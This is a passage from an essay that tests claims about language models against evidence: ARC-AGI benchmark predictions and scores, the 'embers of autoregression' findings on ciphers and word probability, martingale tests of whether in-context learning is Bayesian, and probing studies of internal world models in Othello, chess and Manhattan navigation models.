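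To remedy this, he said, a system would need to search through possible programs for one that fits the examples, with a neural network to suggest where to look. Patel reported that people more optimistic about language models expected developers to solve the problem soon by instead rewarding models for written reasoning that ends in correct answers. Chollet replied that this kind of deliberate thinking was "the very hard and unobvious part".

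### What happened to the scores

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. The model scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which Chollet and Knoop founded to run the contest, has since published two harder tests and now calls the original ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

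ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things out. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all of the games.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
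| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best model at release | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The 3.0% comes from a paper by Chollet and colleagues, and the other scores come from ARC Prize. OpenAI changed o3 between the preview and its release in April 2025, so the two o3 rows may be scores for different systems.

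Chollet's forecast for language models proved wrong within about six months, unless o3 is something other than a language model. He could have invoked his exception, because OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, but he called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

ARC Prize itself predicted that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when they could solve it. That prediction has since failed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra, in its strongest reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers this real progress in generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and closed and follow fixed rules.

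That 96% and the 62.7% in the table come from different set-ups. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. A second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's best score with this second harness was 99.9%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two changes. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results agree with its report. Some of the early failures on these games may therefore have come from the harness rather than an inability to deal with novelty.

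Critics have also questioned what a high ARC score would prove. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) objects that ARC doesn't systematically test whether a solver can apply the same concept in other puzzles. A system that filled the outlines above might have found a narrower rule that happened to work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that the puzzles test abstraction from visible patterns, while science and mathematics depend on abstraction from properties that can't be seen. If that's right, a model could solve every ARC puzzle and still fail at new theoretical work. Neither objection does much to defend the interpolation claim, because Chollet predicted failure on these puzzles in particular.

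### Whether the claim survives reasoning models

Chollet has narrowed his claim over the years. In 2017 he wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras Blog that anything that requires reasoning, including programming, was "out of reach for deep learning models, no matter how much data" they had. That claim ruled out a wide range of abilities, and it was wrong, because models can now program. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, for example, Astra wrote its own small software libraries for the games, including a maze solver and a program to predict where patrols would go.

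After o3, he limited the claim to models that answer without first working through the problem. Those models still "memorize, fetch, apply", he wrote in ARC Prize's announcement. On his account, o3 differs because it searches through possible chains of thought, the written steps that lead to an answer, and each chain works as a new program in plain English.

Chollet had named search as the missing ingredient six months earlier and was already working on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, so the revision wasn't an excuse invented after the event. It also made a prediction that the original claim did not. If search is what matters, a bigger model that answers directly should still do badly, while a model of similar size that reasons in writing should do much better. GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, came out two months after the o3 preview. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, such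 models reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, even after a roughly 50,000-fold increase in scale since 2019, and about 0% on ARC-AGI-2. The revision was progress by Lakatos's test, which requires a revised theory to predict something new that comes true.

But the revision also implicitly gave up Chollet's June 2024 claim that the limit was intrinsic, because a neural network is just a big curve fitted to data, and that going further would take a different type of model. As far as outsiders can tell, o3 is the same type of model. It still assigns probabilities to next tokens, and differs mainly in its post-training and in how much it writes before it answers. Chollet conceded that "we can only speculate" about how it works. He also noted that it differed from the system he had proposed, which would write programs that a computer could check by running them, whereas another model has to judge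 o3's chains of thought. The optimists whom Patel quoted had come closer to describing what OpenAI would build. They can also cite the o3 result as support, so it doesn't favour Chollet's theory over theirs.

They also disagree with Chollet about whether there is a sharp line. He contrasts models with children, who can make sense of new situations with little knowledge. A commenter on the forum post *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* asked why GPT-4 couldn't be like the mediocre child and GPT-6 like the smart one. If the difference is one of degree, scores should improve gradually as models get better at combining what they know. The jump from 5% to 75.7% looks more like Chollet's sharp line, but o3 had both a new kind of training and far more computation per puzzle, so the jump doesn't show which view is right.

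His next predictions had mixed results. In December 2024 he expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and it did. His textbook then said that solving ARC-AGI-2 would take "something beyond current TTA techniques", where TTA, or test-time adaptation, covers both search and extra training during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The prediction failed if Sol works much like o3, only better, but it may have been right if OpenAI added something new. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell, and the prediction can't be tested if its defenders wait for a model's score before deciding whether the model had something new.

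A more direct test is to turn the reasoning off. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with none, 17.5% with low effort and 62.7% with the maximum. In the other harness, the setting made little difference, and Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

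These results pose a problem for the view that written reasoning before each answer makes the difference. They don't refute the search theory, because in a game a model can also search by trying a move, seeing what happens and making a note. The costs fit that explanation. The standard run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791, almost twice as much as the run with maximum effort, so Astra may have replaced thinking with more moves. This is a guess, because ARC Prize's post doesn't compare the number of moves at each setting.

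The grid puzzles would make a cleaner test, since the solver can't try things out on them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a separate category for models that answer the puzzles of the first two tests in a single attempt, without extended reasoning. Chollet's revised claim implies that such models will keep scoring low on new puzzles, however large they become. A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 this way would refute the claim, unless its developers had trained it on many similar puzzles. At present only the developers can check this, because they don't publish their training data.

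## Deriving a model's errors from its training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives mistakes that language models should make from the fact that they are trained to predict the next word, combined with a few further assumptions. The assumptions are needed because next-word prediction is true of every pretrained language model and doesn't rule out any behavior by itself. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The "embers" are traces of that training, which should show up even in tasks that seem unrelated to guessing words, such as decoding a cipher or reversing a list.

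This is a functional explanation at Marr's computational level, and McCoy and colleagues call it teleological, from the Greek word for goal. By the same reasoning, Clark's nutcracker should remember places better than the related scrub jay, because the nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and the jay depends much less on buried food. Experiments found that the nutcracker does remember places better.

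### From the training task to three predictions

The argument starts from three facts about a language model. Its training task is next-token prediction, its training text comes mostly from the internet, and its architecture is a neural network, which picks up statistical regularities and usually does better at things it has seen more often. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a model's accuracy should depend on:

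- how common the task is in internet text, even when a rare task is no more complex than a common one;
- how probable the correct output is as a piece of text, even when the task has only one right answer;
- how probable the input is, though less strongly than the output.

The "even when" clauses make these predictions risky. Reversing a list of words takes no knowledge of which sentences are common, and a person who can do it for one list can do it for another of the same length. If a model had learned the general procedure and applied it without error, the probability of the answer would not affect its accuracy.

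The theory predicts only that one version of a task will be harder for a model than another, not that the model will fail at either. Perfect scores on both versions, or scores of zero on both, therefore wouldn't refute it. A model that made many mistakes, but made them equally often on probable and improbable answers, would count against the theory.

### Why a probable wrong answer can win

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so internet text contains many examples of it.

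Decoding means finding the most probable answer given the coded text. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an answer fits the code. The second, P(answer), is the prior, or how probable the answer is as a piece of text without the code. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is zero for every answer except the right one, so the prior has no effect. A neural network rarely learns a rule that exactly, so some wrong answers have a likelihood slightly above zero, and one with a high enough prior can become more probable than the right answer.

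Suppose the coded sentence ends "a bridge of their bjy", so the right last word is "owl". Suppose also that the model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but that "own" is 100 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. The odds multiply:

(10 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 10

The wrong word is now ten times as probable as the right one. If these are the only two candidates, "own" gets 91% and "owl" gets 9%. In a model that had learned the cipher better, with a likelihood of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "owl", the right word would be ten times as probable as the wrong one despite the same prior. So the bias should shrink as a model gets better at a task, and it should be worst where the model is most uncertain about the rule.

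The numbers here are invented, but the sentence comes from a test by McCoy and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 a coded sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", and it answered "own" instead of "owl".

Bayes' rule is a theorem, so no experiment on a language model could refute it, but experiments could refute the auxiliary assumptions. One is that the model's knowledge of the task is noisy. Another is that its prior follows the frequencies of ordinary text. This could be false, because a model could in principle have learned to ignore those frequencies whenever a prompt asks for decoding. McCoy and colleagues don't think a model literally computes a likelihood and a prior, but they expect its errors to look as if it did.

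*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, derives the other two predictions from the same formula. A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its likelihoods for that task are noisier. Its likelihoods are also noisier for rare inputs, but networks often handle a new input well when it resembles familiar ones, so this effect should appear only occasionally. The prior on the output, by contrast, matters whenever the model is at all uncertain.

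### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and the birthdays of public figures. For the tasks that used sentences, they made three sets of 100 sentences that differed in probability. The probable sentences came from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). For the middle set, they had another model swap in unlikely words that kept the grammar intact ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They made the improbable set by shuffling the words of the middle set ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The researchers also checked that both models could spell, because models read tokens instead of letters. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

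These are some of GPT-4's scores. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues, who discuss the same experiments.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Count letters (answer 30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Task | Put a sentence into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
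| Task | Join the first or the second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that turns "frog" into "ogfray". Its variants differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" becomes "andway" in one and "andhay" in another. The two variants seem equally complex.

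Sorting is a good test of whether the rare versions are harder in themselves. In a large public collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, descending order comes up only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, so the theory predicts little difference between the two. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending order. Sorting backwards is evidently not much harder when the backwards version is common.

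GPT-4's results on shift ciphers support the same conclusion. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Frequency can explain the gap, because a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. The low score can't be due to difficulty, since 2 lies between 1 and 3.

However, frequency doesn't correctly predict the order of GPT-4's performance on the common shifts. Rot-13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents. This is an auxiliary assumption like the one that reconciled Newton's laws with Uranus's unexpected orbit, but only OpenAI has the training text needed to check it.

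Accuracy alone doesn't show that the prior causes the errors, so McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of the probable sentences to an unlikely word with nearly the same spelling, such as "own" to "owl". The theory predicts that a model will wrongly write the likelier word, which is a much riskier prediction than a low score. Both models wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names.

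On shifts that GPT-4 could barely decode, its answers had little to do with the encoded text and were often famous quotations. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the formula, since a model that can't decode the text has only its prior to go on. But the researchers seem to have noticed this pattern only after seeing the errors, so it is weaker evidence than the swapped words.

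The prior can't explain some errors. When asked to decode a sentence about "the definition of a donor", GPT-4 produced one about "the decryption of a cipher", even though those words are less common in general than the correct ones. The prompt had explained what a cipher was, and GPT-4 apparently used vocabulary from the instructions in its answer.

The prediction about inputs did worst. Apart from birthdays, which a model can only know from having read them, the effects were small and mostly not significant. In two of the four counting tests, they were the opposite of what was predicted. These results don't refute McCoy and colleagues, who had said only that inputs would "sometimes" matter, but that word makes the prediction much harder to refute.

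Their claim that outputs matter more than inputs is better supported, and rot-13 is a good test of it. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. The only difference is that decoding produces English from gibberish, while encoding produces gibberish from English. GPT-4 scored 51% on decoding and 21% on encoding.

### Which theory the errors support

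McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which all came out after the preprint of September 2023, so the predictions clearly came before these results. The probability of the output had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it decoded none, so its accuracy could not vary with probability. The other was Claude 3 on acronyms, where it did no better for common words than for rare ones. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but it still did best around the familiar shift of 13.

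Chollet's theory that a model retrieves stored programs also predicts that it should do well on common tasks and badly on rare variants, so the gap between first-letter and second-letter acronyms is not evidence for one account over the other. The effect of the output's probability distinguishes them better, because a stored program for rot-13 should decode "owl" as readily as "own" unless something else in the system biases the output toward familiar text.

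Even that effect may not come from next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models text would likely favour probable text, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. People also read probable sentences more easily. The experiments support the claim that the statistics of the training text shape a model's errors, but they are weaker evidence that the exact training objective matters. Researchers could test these claims better by training two models on texts that differ only in how often a shift of 12 appears, or on the same text with different objectives.

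### What changed when models learned to reason

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues left out post-training, arguing that pretraining takes up much more of a model's training. This became harder to justify in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reran some of the tasks on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens the model used for it, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

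The output's probability still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was highly improbable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4 on rot-13. o1 also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks that varied the output's probability.

McCoy and colleagues found that o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, but many of those scores were close to 100%, which left little room for task frequency to make a difference. They therefore made two of the tasks harder, and o1 did better on the common versions. It sorted words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse when every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the sentences were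 improbable.

o1 sometimes scored about as well on the rare version of a task as on the common one, but used more tokens to do it. For acronyms, it got 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, which took far more tokens. The same happened with easy shift ciphers. For the other three tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens, so longer reasoning can't account for all of the improvement.

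McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the bias towards probable text could persist in models that write out their reasoning. Each step of the reasoning is generated text, so it may lean towards probable wording. A model that compares several lines of reasoning may also select one because its conclusion sounds plausible. They could not check either idea because the reasoning was hidden.

The theory had little chance of failing this test. McCoy and colleagues write that training for reasoning might have made o1 less prone to these errors, but that o1 had probably also been through a lot of next-word prediction, so the errors might remain. They count both the improvement and the remaining errors as consistent with their approach. If the effects had disappeared, they could have credited the new training. A stricter test would require the theory to predict the size of the remaining effect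 from the amounts of each kind of training.

These scores are for o1-preview, which is now two years old, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still do better on probable answers. Researchers who repeat the tests will need harder versions, because o1's sorting results show that a perfect score can hide the effect.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) examined a prior directly in three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 series. They gave each model random strings of letters and had it judge which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each of the 26 shifts a probability of about 4%. All three models clearly preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. This supports the assumption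 that models bring a prior to a task, although the models might simply favor certain numbers. The experiment tested shifts, not sentences, and did not test whether the preferences cause errors.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

*Embers of Autoregression* relies only on a loose resemblance between a model's behavior and Bayes' rule. Other researchers have made a stricter claim about in-context learning, where a model is given examples of a task in its prompt and can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this is a form of Bayesian inference, and several other groups have argued for versions of the same idea.

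Suppose a prompt contains "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and then "Turkey:". The pattern could be capitals or largest cities, and both examples fit both. A learner that started out undecided should give Ankara and Istanbul equal chances. If the prompt also includes "Australia: Canberra", only capitals fit, and the learner should answer Ankara. In general, a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average over all the tasks it considers possible:

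P(next | examples) = Σ P(next | task) × P(task | examples)

The weights P(task | examples) come from Bayes' rule, so each new example shifts weight towards the tasks that fit it. If the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as how often a bent coin lands heads, an integral replaces the sum.

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can be refuted without knowing the model's prior over tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a property that every Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior. They needed such a property because a strange enough prior could account for almost any prediction.

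### Predictions that must not drift

The property concerns what happens when a model treats its own predictions as data. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees 6 heads in 8 flips. The formula (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) gives a 70% chance of heads on the next flip. The learner then generates that flip at random from its own prediction, adds it to the record and predicts again.

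| Invented flip | How often | New chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 70% | 8/11, or 72.7% |
| Tails | 30% | 7/11, or 63.6% |

The average of the new predictions is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, the same as the original prediction. The prediction in any single run will move up or down, but the average stays at 0.7 however many flips the learner invents, because the invented flips contain no information about the coin that the learner didn't already have.

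If a model's probability of heads rises to 75% after it generates heads and stays at 70% after it generates tails, its average probability of heads rises to 73.5% without any new flips of the coin.

In probability theory, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. For the predictions of a model, Falck and colleagues write the condition as

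P(item n+1 | first n items) = P(item n+k | first n items), for every k

So a model that has seen 50 patients must give the same forecast for patient 51 as for patient 100 if it has no information that distinguishes them. For example, a drug company halfway through a trial of 100 people might use a language model to predict the results for the other 50. If the model's predictions drift, the trial's conclusion about the drug can depend on the order in which the company fills in the missing patients.

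The condition holds for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order doesn't matter. Repeated flips of one coin are exchangeable, unlike daily temperatures in spring. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a system's predictions treat the data as exchangeable exactly when they have the form of the weighted average above. Exchangeable predictions can't drift, so a model that drifts on coin flips can't be a Bayesian learner of this kind, whatever its prior.

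### How the models did

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They put artificial data into the prompt and had each model continue the series many times. Then they checked whether later items had the same average as the first generated item, and whether items were related to one another as Bayesian inference requires. A finite sample always shows some drift by chance, so they ran a Bayesian program through the same procedure to set limits on how much drift to allow. The program's prior hardly affected these limits. In one setting, a very different prior moved them by about one part in 10,000.

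| Data in the prompt | Items shown | Items invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the limits, except GPT-4 on two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and disease, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

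They also checked whether the models grew more certain at the rate a Bayesian learner would. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the coin shrinks at a known rate as it sees more flips. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral and the large GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They have falsified its exact form, but a neural network shouldn't be expected to satisfy an equation exactly. As they discuss, long runs are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Such errors may explain the violations in the long series of coin flips. The results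 on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on patient data are more damaging to the hypothesis, because there the models generated only half as many items as they had been given.

The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the data were deliberately simple. Simple data make the test unambiguous because the right answer is known, but they also make it less like the prompts people write, where the examples might be translations or customer complaints.

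### What a defender could give up

One could defend the Bayesian theory by claiming only that models approximate Bayesian inference over short sequences. Most of the results on short series of coin flips agree with that. But the claim is testable only if someone sets a limit on the size of the error before the next experiment. Falck and colleagues tried to be fair to this weaker claim by working out how large a violation to accept from an approximate learner and by removing outliers before computing their statistics.

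Another defence would restrict the Bayesian theory to pretrained models, since it is about what a model learns by predicting text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the large GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the reason. But post-training can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment with bell-curve numbers the pretrained models failed and the post-trained GPT-3.5 passed.

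A defender could also drop the assumption that models treat the examples as exchangeable. Order nearly always matters in ordinary text, so a model might reasonably assign some probability to a trend in a series of flips, and the predictions of a Bayesian learner that does this can drift. But every language model assigns probabilities to whole sequences and predicts by conditioning on what came before, so every one of them is Bayesian in a loose sense. Without exchangeability, the theory rules out very little until someone specifies which patterns the model gives prior probability to, and how much.

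Ku and colleagues claim more modestly that a Bayesian model can help us understand a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the ideal answer show what remains to be explained. On this view, drifting predictions are something to investigate rather than a refutation. But the Bayesian answer is then only a standard for comparison. To predict errors, researchers must also specify which way a language model will depart from it and on which tasks, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that GPT-4 would turn an "owl" into an "own".

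## The claim that a model builds an internal model of the world

Critics of language models often say that the models fail because they lack a world model, while defenders say that they succeed because they have one. Feldstein objects that the critics' explanation makes no falsifiable prediction, but it can make one if its users define the term. Under one testable definition, a language model has a world model of some system, such as a board game or a city's streets, if two conditions hold:

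1. Its activations encode the current state of the system that the text describes.
2. Its output depends on that encoding.

Researchers check the first condition with a probe, a small model trained to read a property off the activations of a larger one. A probe can sometimes predict the property well from very little information, so they also run it on an untrained network with random weights. They check the second condition by changing the encoded state but not the text.

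Under this definition, the claim that a model has a world model is false if the probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, or if editing the encoded state doesn't change the output. The claim that it lacks one is false if the output follows the edited state even where that state conflicts with the text, because a model that only tracked which words tend to follow which would keep following the text. Both claims apply only to the specific thing being represented, since a model could track a chessboard but not who is in the room in a story.

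### A board recovered from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs over, changing their colour. Every move must flip at least one disc. A list of past moves shows where the discs are but not their current colours, and the legal next moves depend on those colours.

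Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, from games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data contained no rules or pictures of a board. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

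They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% when applied to an untrained network.

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers edited the board encoded in the activations to test whether the model used it. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there, without changing the list of moves given to the model. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position. It would have averaged 2.68 if the edit had had no effect.

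Li and colleagues repeated this edit on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is strong evidence that the model isn't looking up remembered games, because no game in the training data could have led to these boards.

### A chessboard from human games

Random games are unusual data, and the same techniques had worked poorly on a model trained on Othello games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the roughly 130,000 human games had been too few. He trained a model with 50 million weights on 16 million chess games that people had played online. It read the games one character at a time, in the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the weakest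 level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen used linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations and so can compute very little beyond what the model has already computed. Earlier linear probes for Othello had got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes used the wrong labels. The Othello model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and linear probes can recover the board state when squares are labelled that way. The earlier failure had therefore refuted an auxiliary assumption, that the model encodes discs as black or white.

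For chess, a probe classifies each square as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours. Karvonen's best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in new games, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. The random network's figure is probably high because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece, so a probe's accuracy means little without this comparison.

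Karvonen next took 5,000 positions and edited the model's activations to delete a piece it was about to move. After the edit, 92.0% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, typically because the model moved the missing piece. In one example, the edit also made the other pawns harder to read from the activations.

The model had also learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps it predict their next moves. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on the random network. When Karvonen pushed the activations in the direction of "strong player", the model's win rate in games that began with 20 random moves rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One possible reason is that the random opening had made the model predict a weak player's moves.

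Feldstein accepts that Karvonen's model has a world model, but says nobody knows why it is enough for some tasks and not others. Two tests by the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and his colleagues are relevant to that question.

### Good directions and an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's ability to make legal moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. In its example, a version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

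Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whole sequences of moves. If two taxi routes reach the same street corner and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two routes reach different corners, the model should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other, which they call distinction.

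Three models were trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. The compression and distinction scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
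|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. A few random errors would not have produced this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

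Detours exposed the same weakness. The shortest-route model gave valid directions 99% of the time without detours, but only about two thirds of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a different legal one. At a 10% chance, it almost always failed. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when random detours replaced half of its turns.

The Othello models showed a similar contrast. Li and colleagues' model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. Random play reaches the same position in many different ways, which may force a model to learn the position itself.

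### Lost on a correct map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) looked inside the random-walk taxi model and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination, without changing the directions it had followed. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead.

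This model has a world model of Manhattan by the two-part definition. The impossible streets on its map come from errors in tracking its position. The model stores about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. In training, a typical route began 9 moves from its destination, but in the test that produced the strange map, the typical distance was 32. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but is not legal at the true one.

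If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should reduce the errors. Beckmann and colleagues did this throughout each ride. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So the model losing track of its position accounts for some of the failures. The last two scores are still far from perfect, so either the correction was too crude or something else also goes wrong.

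Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections with 90% accuracy from those models, and found little sign of the streets connecting them. Both models encoded the direction of the destination. All three models implied impossible maps, but apparently for different reasons, which nobody could have identified from the directions they gave alone.

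### Orbits without gravity

A world model should also be useful for tasks other than the one that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on a planet:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

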